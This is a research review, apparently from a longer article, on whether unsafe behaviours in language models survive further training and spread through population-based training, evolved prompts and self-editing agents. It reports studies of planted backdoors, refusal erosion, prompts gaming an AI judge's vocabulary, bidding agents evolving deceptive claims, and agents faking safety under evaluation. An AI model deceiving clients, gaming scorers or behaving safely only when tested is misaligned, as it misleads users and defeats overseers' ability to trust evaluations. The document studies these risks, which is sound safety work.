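Researchers have taken a single language model with a known behaviour, trained it further on something else, and measured how much of the behaviour remained. This estimates the effect of training between two rankings, which is the parent-to-offspring term of the Price equation, but the experiments include no selection.

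### Refusals lost in self-training

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) tracks how often language models refuse harmful requests as the models train on problems they generate themselves. The paper calls this self-evolution, but it involves no population, ranking or copying. In one version, a model practises mathematical reasoning, and gradient descent makes its higher-scoring answers more likely. In the other, the same model proposes tasks and solves them. The reward, the counterpart of fitness, depends only on performance at these tasks.

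After 500 steps of the first version, all three models refused far fewer of the 520 harmful test requests.

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.04% | 69.85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98.65% | 75.38% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 96.22% | 72.13% |

The second version produced similar losses, and most of the decline came in the first 200 steps.

No model copied another, so the drop in refusals wasn't inherited. Further training caused this change in behaviour, but it isn't clear from refusal rates alone whether the models learned to comply or returned to a tendency they had before their original safety training.

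Nobody has trained a PBT population this way, but all its members would probably lose refusals at about the same time. Copying would reduce refusals further only if the members that lost the most refusals also scored better.

Liu and colleagues also tested a safeguard. Before training, they identified the internal features that contribute most to refusal, fewer than 2% of the total, and added a penalty for changing how strongly those features respond. Refusal rates then stayed above 95% in all three models. Task performance was slightly lower with the safeguard. A larger model, Gemma-2-9B, scored 64.58 with it and 64.72 without it. After 5,000 steps, Gemma-2-2B scored 45.37 with it and 45.82 without it, but refused 95.81% of harmful requests instead of 61.24%.

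The method may have a larger drawback for ordinary users. For Llama, the paper reports only that the model refused less than 18% of harmless requests at the chosen penalty strength. The figures also need replication, because the paper gives two different values for that strength, 0.1 and 0.8, and the same unprotected refusal rate, 69.85%, for two different models. The method protects a behaviour that engineers have already identified, so it can't find failures that nobody has looked for.

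### Safety training that mostly survived

Further training doesn't always erode safety this quickly. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) first trained four models to use simulated tools more safely, for example by checking a patient's records before changing a dosage, and then trained them for helpfulness alone. Compared with models trained only for helpfulness, they kept 84% of their safety advantage.

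Plaut suggests that a safety-trained model may already be close to the best available solution for helpfulness, so further training would change it little. The training method may also limit change, because it penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, which in the second stage was the safety-trained model.

Selection could still reduce the behaviour even if training preserves it. Across all of Plaut's training configurations, safer models were less helpful, with a correlation of about −0.88. If a PBT population showed the same correlation and the program ranked members by helpfulness, 20% truncation would lower average safety by about half a standard deviation in the first round. The correlation within a single population could be much weaker, though, because Plaut deliberately varied the training objective between configurations.

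### Behaviours that researchers planted

To study unwanted behaviours, researchers plant them in models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when a particular trigger was present, then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) summarises that work and reports that such behaviours could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise the trigger better.

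Training that is not aimed at removing a behaviour is more relevant to a PBT population, where nobody knows the behaviour exists. Huang and colleagues tested a version of this in a model that uses software tools. They planted one triggered behaviour, then trained in a second one with a different trigger. In 115 experiments, the second round of training erased the first behaviour about 56% of the time. The first behaviour survived intact in about 15% of cases and in a weaker form in about 10%.

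In the remaining 19% or so, the old trigger set off the new behaviour. These models would have passed a test that checked only whether the original action was gone, although they still reacted to the trigger. When the two triggers were of the same general type, the first behaviour never survived intact.

Planting two to four behaviours together made them harder to remove, and later training erased only about 36% of them. However, the models rarely kept the first behaviour after the researchers had also trained away the second. In 35 of 40 such runs, the original trigger then produced the original action less than 5% of the time.

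These rates probably don't carry over to PBT. The second round of training taught a new response to a trigger, which is more likely than training on puzzles or translation to interfere with an existing response.

### Behaviours that faded quickly

Some planted behaviours weaken after very little training. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) examines models made to withhold answers they could otherwise give. In all of the earlier models it tested, one or two training steps on two examples each brought back some correct answers. The paper's own model was more robust, giving the answer at most 3% of the time through 64 steps of one kind of unrelated training.

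*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* studied models that had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow, harmful data. Training them on a few hundred harmless examples restored their alignment. Behaviour that is this easy to remove also complicates audits that use fine-tuning to draw out hidden behaviour. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that the fine-tuning may accidentally erase the behaviour and make the audit look successful.

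How a model learned a behaviour seems to affect how long the behaviour lasts. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) compared two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned not to act harmfully in its own interest. One had learned this only from example answers, while the other had first trained on documents about the underlying principles. Both then received the same harmless training. At the worst point, the first version had lost 88% of the effect and the second 39%. The experiment used one run per version, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

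Accuracy on difficult science questions recovered during the same training. A selection metric based on those questions would have risen while the behaviour disappeared, so an engineer watching only the score would not have noticed the change. A failure could also disappear this way without anyone knowing it had existed.

The content of later training also affects how well a behaviour survives. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) planted useful conditional behaviours and found that they often survived further training on general instructions but could weaken after training on code, which differed more from the earlier data.

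Planted behaviours may be a poor guide to failures that arise within population-based training itself. A copy resumes training on the same task as its source. A failure that arose during that training has already lasted through some of it, and the training may even have produced it. A planted behaviour comes from different data, so ordinary training might remove it more easily. This is an inference, and the changed settings after copying could still destabilise either kind of behaviour.

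### Telling a relapse from a new failure

Further training can partly bring back a suppressed failure. If a failure disappears from a source but reappears in its copy, a control is therefore needed before concluding that the copy inherited it in a hidden form. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) trained models to stop following cues in their prompts, then gave them 125 steps of harmless training. On the Gemma model, cue following rose again, and the training methods lost 19% to 45% of their improvement.

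But the original model, which had never received the treatment, also followed cues more often after the harmless training. Once the researchers subtracted that increase, the relapse on Gemma was too small to distinguish from random variation between runs. Most of the apparent relapse was probably a new effect of the later training.

A similar control would work in PBT. After copying, an engineer could train both the copy and an unrelated member that never had the failure, using the same data and settings. If the failure appears equally often in both, inheritance is not needed to explain it.

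### Traits passed through training data

A model can also acquire a trait from another model without copying its weights. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded outputs that contained anything besides numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes began to prefer owls too.

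In those experiments, the teacher and student had to start from the same model, or from models that behaved alike. Cloud and colleagues proved that if the two start with the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, can't move the student further from the teacher as measured by the teacher's training loss. Changes that help the student reproduce the numbers can therefore also bring it closer to the teacher's preferences.

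Training on data a model generates passes on its behaviour only partially. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeated the process for ten generations, each time training a fresh copy of the base model on numbers generated by its predecessor. The original teachers mentioned owls in every test answer. The first generation did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, compared with none of 300 answers from the base model. Copying the original teachers' weights ten times without further training would have kept the rate at 100%.

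(The rates may not be typical. Vo and colleagues ran three chains of models and chose two of the starting teachers because most of their output passed the filter.)

The test conditions mattered as much as the number of generations. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt (the standing instructions used in training), the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed a shift in the teachers' direction. So whether a test detects a behaviour can depend on the instructions the model is given.

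Researchers disagree about when this kind of transfer happens. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it when they trained only a small add-on to the model's weights (LoRA, a common way to save computation), but not when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two different model families for three animal preferences. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer without either a shared starting model or LoRA. The effect may extend beyond harmless preferences, since *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned skills and triggered behaviours can transfer between models with the same base.

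Standard PBT has no such channel, because members don't train on one another's output. The channel could matter if engineers replaced a weak member with a fresh model trained on a strong member's answers, perhaps hoping to avoid copying its failures, or if all members trained on a shared pool of generated data. Populations of language models often meet the condition of a common starting model, as the one in the PBT study by Xu and colleagues did. The fresh networks that Wan and colleagues trained to imitate an older one did not meet it, because they started from random weights.

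### What the optimiser state can carry

Some versions of PBT copy the optimiser state, the record of past gradients, along with the weights. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (Xu, 2026), a separate study from the PBT one, shows that this record can affect later behaviour. Xu compared small language models trained on numbers from an owl-preferring teacher with models trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher, then transferred only the running average of past gradients from the first group to the second.

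The transfer didn't change the recipient's weights, so its answers immediately afterward were exactly the same as before. As it continued training, now without any data from the owl-preferring teacher, its weights and internal activity began to diverge from those of a model that hadn't received the transfer.

How the preference for owls changed depended on the later training. When Xu continued training models with the same stored difference in three specially designed ways, the preference fell in one, rose in another and hardly changed in the third. Across 42 ordinary continuations that differed only in the random order of their data, the effect was positive in 29 and negative in 13.

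Testing a PBT copy as soon as it is made could therefore miss something it received from its source. How much this matters over a whole run is unknown, because Xu followed the models for only 8 to 16 updates and PBT rounds are often thousands of updates apart. The effects were still growing at 16 updates, but they could fade later.

### Which failures are likely to last

The experiments suggest some conditions under which an inherited failure would persist, although applying them to PBT is an inference.

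A failure should last longer when gradient descent barely changes the weights that produce it. Leaving the failure out of the reward does not guarantee this. The reward in Liu and colleagues' experiments did not measure refusals, yet the models lost about a quarter of them within 500 steps, presumably because updates that improved reasoning also changed weights involved in refusing. A failure would be more likely to persist if it shared few weights with the skills being trained, or if it helped with the task, since training would then reinforce it.

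Further training is unlikely to correct a failure directly if its trigger is rare. Suppose a trigger appears once in every 100,000 training episodes, and a copy trains for 10,000 episodes before the next ranking. The chance that the copy encounters the trigger is about 10%, and even then training can correct the behaviour only if the reward penalises it. But training can also remove a behaviour as a side effect. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the later training usually erased the first behaviour without using its trigger.

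More frequent copying gives gradient descent less time to remove a failure before selection can copy it again. Suppose that each member with a failure fills an average of 5% more places per round than a member without it, and that every 10,000 steps of training remove the failure from 10% of the members that have it. If copying happens every 10,000 steps, the failure eventually disappears. If copying happens every 1,000 steps and the advantage per round stays the same, training removes the failure from only about 1% of those members between rounds, and the share of members with the failure settles at about 78%.

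If a failure is unrelated to the score, the expected share of members that have it depends only on the total amount of training, not on the interval.

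## Evolved prompts and agents that rewrite themselves

In prompt evolution, a language model usually rewrites each copied prompt, so an inherited failure persists only if the rewrite keeps or reintroduces it.

Fernando and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced an early example, Promptbreeder, in 2023. Each member of its population holds task prompts, such as advice on solving a maths problem, and a mutation prompt that tells a language model how to rewrite them. Promptbreeder scores a member by how well the model answers a batch of training questions using that member's task prompts. It then picks two members at random and overwrites the worse one with a rewritten copy of the better one, much like the binary tournaments in some versions of PBT. The mutation prompts change too, so the way the population rewrites its prompts also evolves.

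A mutation prompt has no score of its own and spreads when it belongs to a member whose task prompts do well. Suppose a mutation prompt tends to strip out caveats, and none of the training questions needs a caveat. If the member carrying it wins its tournaments, that tendency spreads too and keeps affecting later copies.

GEPA (Agrawal et al., 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) uses more information when it rewrites a prompt. A language model reads a record of what happened on a few tasks, along with any written feedback, and revises the prompt. If the revision does better on those tasks, GEPA adds it to a pool and scores it on a larger set. It draws later parents from the prompts that score best on at least one task in that set, instead of only from those with the best average. This preserves specialists, but it also lets a prompt with a harmful line keep producing offspring because it is the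 best on a single task.

### What one rewrite can change

The customer-service prompt in the earlier example contains a sentence that promises refunds. If each rewrite has a 10% chance of deleting that sentence, it has about a 35% chance of surviving ten rewrites and about a 0.5% chance of surviving fifty. A network's weights have no equivalent of this one-step deletion, because gradient descent usually weakens or strengthens a behaviour over many small steps.

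A rewrite can also add the sentence promising refunds to a prompt that never had it. The same language model usually does all the rewriting, so if it tends to add such promises, the sentence will appear in unrelated lineages and look as if it had spread by copying. An engineer could test for this tendency by giving the rewriter several prompts without the sentence and counting how often it adds a refund promise.

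Prompt optimisation can also remove useful instructions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a theoretical comparison of ways to exploit a score, includes a practical example of a prompt-optimisation system that removed correct compliance rules because some of the labels it learned from were corrupted. The rules were scored as mistakes, so removing them appeared to be an improvement.

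Engineers can read an evolved prompt, which is an advantage over weights. They can easily spot a refund promise or a test answer that the rewriter has pasted into the instructions. But as Wahi points out, a one-line instruction can change behaviour a great deal while a long addition changes almost nothing, and the same line can have different effects on different inputs. A harmless-looking instruction such as "Keep answers short" might lead a model to leave out the warning about mixing two medicines. Someone would have to test the prompt on questions about medicines to find out.

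Every prompt in the population also runs on the same model. If that model has learned a wrong fact about a drug, every prompt produces the wrong answer unless it happens to correct the error. If no prompt corrects it, then in the Price equation the failure has no variance for selection to act on. Other failures do vary, because one prompt may bring out a tendency that another suppresses. But deleting the first prompt leaves the tendency in the model, and a later rewrite could bring it out again.

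### Exploiting a score through weights, selection and prompts

Wahi's earlier work on a production system provides the best practical example of a score rising without any improvement in the task. A language model judged another model's reports on whether they found the right defects and whether their reasoning matched a reference. One rewritten prompt raised the pass rate for reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The model's precision in identifying defects did not change.

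This failure raised the score, so anyone who looked only at the pass rate would have copied that prompt. The second measurement revealed the failure. This is one case from one developer's system, so it doesn't show how often prompt evolution produces such exploits.

Wahi then asks whether some ways of optimising are more exposed to a faulty score than others, and compares three: training the weights, sampling many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, and revising the prompt. The illustration uses five possible outputs and no language model. It has two flawed scorers: A, which overrates two rare, low-quality outputs, and B, which overrates the most common output, which is worthless.

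| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Before any optimisation, average true quality is 0.3085. As a stand-in for weight training, Wahi multiplies each output's probability by exp(λ × score), where λ sets the strength of optimisation, and rescales so the probabilities sum to one. Under scorer A, true quality first rises to about 0.67 as output c becomes more common, then falls to 0.398 at λ = 20 because d and e score even higher than c.

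The same formula describes a very large population under softmax selection with exact copying, the kind Eicher simulated. At Eicher's lower selection strength, β = 5, four rounds of copying would match λ = 20. So in this example a population could pass its best point and lose most of the gain within four rounds, while its score kept rising.

Keeping the best of several samples produces a similar curve. True quality peaks at 0.68 with eight samples. With 100 samples it is 0.29, slightly worse than with no selection, and it approaches 0.10 as the number of samples grows and output e is selected almost every time. Before selection, output e accounts for one in 200 samples, so a small test of the scorer would probably miss the fault that determines the result when many samples are drawn.

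A prompt in the example can shift probability only a limited amount in either direction. Under scorer A, this limit stops optimisation at a true quality of 0.603, before output e takes over. Under scorer B, the limit doesn't protect quality, because the fault is in an output that was already common. The score rises to 0.870 while true quality falls to 0.042. Weight training and sampling also reduce quality under B.

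So the three methods have no fixed order of safety. Their order depends on whether they can reach the outputs that the scorer misjudges. Wahi chose the numbers to illustrate this and doesn't claim that real prompts shift probabilities in this way.

The paper also derives a limit on how much a scorer can be fooled. Suppose the scorer's errors on individual outputs all lie within a range of width M. Then optimisation can change its average error by at most

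M√(d/2)

where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of outputs has moved from where it started. The limit is often too loose to be useful, but it applies to weights, sampling and prompts alike. It also shows why a cap on the number of edited words is a weak safeguard: the formula depends on how much the outputs change, not on how much the text does.

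A more practical safeguard in Wahi is the impossible test case, a question whose reference answer is deliberately wrong. A prompt that passes probably has access to the answers or exploits some other fault in the scoring. Such a test case can catch leaked answers, but it wouldn't catch the refund promise.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In the production example, the prompt adopted the judge's vocabulary. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, studied a setting where agents can win by lying. They wrote 50 scenarios in which two language-model agents bid for a contract. In one, a client wants an online shop built within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer could do it within the budget but needs 21 days, and a senior one could finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise to meet both conditions.

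A third model plays the client, who sees only what the bidders say and picks a winner. A separate auditor also sees the bidders' true costs and abilities and counts their false claims, but has no influence on the outcome. Winning is therefore the selection metric, and the auditor's count is a held-out measure. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor. In a check on 50 sessions, it agreed with human experts on the winner 96% of the time and was fairly accurate at spotting false statements.

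The bidder takes part in a session, reflects on why it won or lost and rewrites its own instructions. The table shows six models before and after this single revision, when the instructions explicitly allowed deception.

| Model | Win rate | Sessions with a false claim | False claims per session | Turns with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 12% → 56% | 94% → 98% | 3.88 → 3.82 | 70% → 82% |
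| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 24% | 92% → 94% | 3.17 → 3.74 | 66% → 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% → 30% | 94% → 96% | 3.88 → 3.92 | 64% → 70% |
| GPT-5 | 8% → 46% | 98% → 96% | 3.58 → 3.84 | 78% → 86% |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 42% | 90% → 90% | 3.42 → 3.84 | 50% → 64% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 6% → 46% | 94% → 98% | 3.40 → 3.72 | 72% → 82% |

Win rates also rose when the instructions did not mention deception, from 2–10% to 20–48%. The share of turns with a false claim again rose for every model.

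Ying and colleagues conclude that competition makes agents drift towards deception, but nearly all the bidders were lying from the start, though they did come to spread their false claims over more turns. Qwen's win rate rose by 44 percentage points while it made slightly fewer false claims, so much of the gain must have come from something other than the number of false claims, such as more persuasive or better-chosen claims.

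The starting win rates are also hard to interpret. They are identical to those from another test in the paper, in which each bidder makes one proposal and there is no debate. In that test, the first bidder won 12% of the time with Qwen and the second bidder 2%, although the client was told to choose one of the two. If the figures after the revision come from longer sessions, the change of format could explain part of the improvement.

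In a smaller test with ten scenarios, some bidders were advised to stay honest while they revised their instructions. Gemini won every contest with this advice, so openly encouraging lies wasn't necessary to win. But the auditor still found false claims in about 40% of its turns, and more false claims in total than when it revised its instructions without guidance. Advising a model to value honesty as it rewrites its prompt evidently doesn't guarantee that the new prompt will produce honest behavior.

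Ying and colleagues took instructions that had evolved in one scenario and used them unchanged in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won all nine with instructions from bidders encouraged to deceive, while Qwen won about two thirds with instructions from bidders encouraged to be honest. An engineer who copied a winning prompt to new tasks could therefore also spread its deceptive strategy, at least if those tasks were similar to the original.

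This experiment had no population, and only one bidder changed its instructions, once. At most, it shows an agent strengthening a failure that it already had and that raised its score. Copying the winning bidders would barely change the share that lie, because more than 90% already do, which leaves little variation to select from. Copying could still favour the bidders whose lies are most convincing to the client.

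### Agents that edit their own code

A coding agent is a language model together with a program that gives it tools and instructions and determines what it does next. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which such agents improve by editing that program, while the underlying language model stays fixed. A new agent inherits all of its parent's code except what the parent changes.

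The system starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each of 80 iterations, it picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of being picked is never zero, rises roughly in proportion to its benchmark score, and falls with the number of working children it already has. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system scores the new agent and archives it if it runs and can still edit code.

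On SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair tasks, the best agent solved 50.0%, compared with 20.0% for the original. On the full Polyglot set, which covers several programming languages, the figure rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Unlike PBT, the archive never overwrites an agent, so a failure that first appears in a descendant can't reach every member, but it can still become common. Suppose the system chose parents completely at random and edits never removed the failure. (This is an original calculation, and the real rule for choosing parents would change the figures.) A failure that first appeared in the second agent would end up in half of the archive on average, with any share from almost none to almost all about equally likely. One that first appeared in the 40th agent would end up in 2.5% on average. A neutral failure in one of 40 PBT members would also end up in 2.5% of members on average,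 but because it has a 2.5% chance of spreading to all of them.

An engineer who finds a failure in the best agent can therefore go back to an earlier one that lacks it. In a PBT population, this is impossible after fixation unless someone has saved old checkpoints. Going back doesn't help if the failure was in the first agent or in the language model, because every archived agent began with both.

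Zhang and colleagues compared this with a version that keeps no archive and always edits its latest working agent. That version made less progress because one bad edit held back everything that followed. Every later agent would likewise inherit an unmeasured failure until some edit happened to remove it.

The archive keeps agents that score worse than their parents, which lets the system recover from a temporary setback. The best SWE-bench agent descended from two such agents. However, a failure that lowers the score can survive for the same reason. The archive excludes only agents that have lost the ability to edit code.

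The improvements carried over to tests that weren't used for selection. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about double the original agent's 14.2%. The one that evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with the original's 20.0%. With a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks and the original 19.0%. This is good evidence that the agents didn't merely exploit quirks of one benchmark. But all these tests measure whether the agent's code works, so they wouldn't detect a failure such as leaving passwords in a log file.

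Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that if benchmarks leave out properties such as safety, self-improvement "could amplify misalignment over successive generations". They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored their code changes, and found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. But they don't report how often any unmeasured failure occurred in each generation, so their warning remains a prediction.

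A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides evolution by the productivity of a clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). This measure resembles the lineage exponent in Harris's model. Selecting on it should work against a shortcut that helps an agent now but makes its descendants harder to improve. A failure that never affects the benchmark in any generation would still not affect the clade's score.

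### Failures in models, memory, tools and workflows

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest early source of safety measurements from before and after agents change themselves. It separately covers agents that retrain their model, collect memories, build tools or rearrange their workflow, the sequence of steps they follow in a task.

The model experiments add to the evidence that further training can erode refusals. Several models gave safe answers less often after training on tasks they had generated themselves. Shao and colleagues trained two models with seven billion parameters for 200 steps, tested them every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

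An agent's memory can greatly change its behavior without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through software tasks for three rounds and write down the strategies it learned. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the tasks and 54.4% with its notes in context, although the notes came from ordinary programming work. When the researchers told it to treat the notes only as references, the refusal rate rose to 66.9%.

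They also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. It behaved safely until about round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, which taught it to offer refunds more freely. The agent was scored on the customer's rating, which did not include the cost to the company. This sudden change differs from the gradual decline in the model experiments. A copy of the agent made at round 50 would seem fine, but one made at round 60 would carry the habit in its memory.

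The tool experiments come closest to measuring inheritance, because a stored tool passes unchanged from one task to the next. In each of 25 cases, an agent first did a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive, and could save the tool it wrote. It then got a similar job with a hidden danger, such as an archive designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the second job ended unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases.

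In 34.5% of all cases, the stored tool was faulty. In another 31.0%, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. So only about half of the unsafe outcomes came from an inherited flaw, and replacing the tool would not have prevented the rest. Agents were even worse at judging other people's code. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects, the highest refusal rate among six models was only 7.28% of the 371 samples.

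The workflow experiment is the closest of the four to selection on a metric. Over 20 iterations, a program called AFlow searched for a better workflow for a coding agent, judging each one by its results on programming problems. Shao and colleagues kept the workflow with the best programming score and tested its safety separately. The share of harmful requests refused fell from 36.3% with the original workflow to 5.6% with the selected one, and the share that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

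The selected workflow produced three independent answers and then chose one or combined them. This is a sensible way to improve code, but the final step tended to select the most complete answer, which for a harmful request is often the most dangerous one.

If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of refusal, and the final step always chose a non-refusal when one was available, 4.8% of requests would still end in a refusal, close to the observed 5.6%. But real attempts at the same request probably tend to have the same outcome, which would leave more refusals, so other changes in the workflow may also have contributed.

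The failure raises the score indirectly, because the step that improves ordinary code also filters out refusals. It would spread wherever engineers copied the workflow. However, the experiment measured safety only at the beginning and the end, and had no comparison group of workflows chosen at random. It can't show whether safety fell in one step or many, or how much selection contributed to the drop.

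*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the memory and tool tests with 11 newer models. The memory test used 40 prepared cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which the agent's memory contained earlier actions and their ratings. In customer service, ten of the models almost never acted unsafely without these memories but did so in 90% to 100% of cases with them. The eleventh, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never acted unsafely in any of the four areas.

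Memories don't cause every failure that occurs when they are present. In sales, the same ten models already acted unsafely in 40% to 80% of cases without any memory, so only the increase above that could be due to memory. Each area had about ten cases, so small differences between models mean little. Still, the result for Claude shows that the same flawed memory can affect models very differently.

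Reusing a self-made tool ended unsafely in 24% to 56% of cases, and the models adopted malicious code from outside in 82% to 95%. A warning in the prompt reduced adoption of malicious code from 95% to under 3% for Gemini 3 Pro but had almost no effect on some other models. With the warning, Kimi K2 reused tools unsafely in 52% of cases instead of 40%, a difference of only three cases out of 25. These tests had one or two stages, so they show that an agent can carry a fault into its next task, but not what happens over many generations.

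### Whether the gap between evaluation and use widens

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security risks, makes the stronger claim that evolution rewards agents that appear safe in evaluation but behave unsafely in use, and that the gap between how safe agents appear and how safely they behave therefore grows with each generation.

Lin and colleagues compare three kinds of agent. An openly unsafe agent fails the evaluation and leaves no descendants. A genuinely safe one passes, but its caution reduces its performance somewhat, a loss called the "safety tax". An agent that is safe only during evaluation passes and loses less performance, so it should leave the most descendants. In support, they cite research at Anthropic in which a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks also became misaligned in other ways, including pretending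 to be aligned.

That finding shows that one model can acquire such behaviour during training, but the study did not follow a population over generations or measure a growing gap. The claim is an argument about what selection should do, and it is weakest in explaining how the deceptive agent gains an advantage. If the score comes only from evaluation, an agent that behaves safely there still loses score to the safety tax. Its unsafe behaviour in use then adds nothing to its score, so the failure is score-neutral.

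Faking safety in tests gives an agent an advantage if selection also depends on its performance in use. In Ofria's experiment with self-copying programs, mutants that behaved well in the test environment copied themselves faster in the main one, and they spread because of that speed. This could also apply to the many self-evolving agents that learn from their work with users, but not to a population of prompts that engineers rank only on a fixed set of questions. In that population, an agent could gain from faking safety only if faking took less effort during the test than being safe.

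Fixed tests can become less informative for another reason. In Eicher's simulation, when the test did not detect harm, selection left the amount of harm roughly unchanged but made the remaining harm harder to find with that test. The gap between measured and actual harm can therefore widen even if no agent recognises that it is being evaluated. However, members of the simulated population never learn.

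Lin and colleagues also estimate that if each generation lost 1% of its remaining safety compliance, about 40% would be gone after 50 generations. The arithmetic is right (0.99 to the power of 50 is 0.605), but the 1% is an assumption. The service agent that Shao and colleagues tracked didn't decline at a steady rate. In a population, a lineage could also recover if a rewrite removed the fault or engineers went back to an older agent.

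Testing the claim would require running the same safety test on agents from every generation under two conditions, one that looks like the evaluation and one that looks like ordinary use. An archive like the one Zhang and colleagues kept would suit this because it preserves each agent and its parent. If the gap between the two results is wider in later agents, and agents with a wide gap also leave more descendants than their peers, selection is a likely cause. If the gap grows equally in lineages that the program extends at random, the rewriting is probably producing it.
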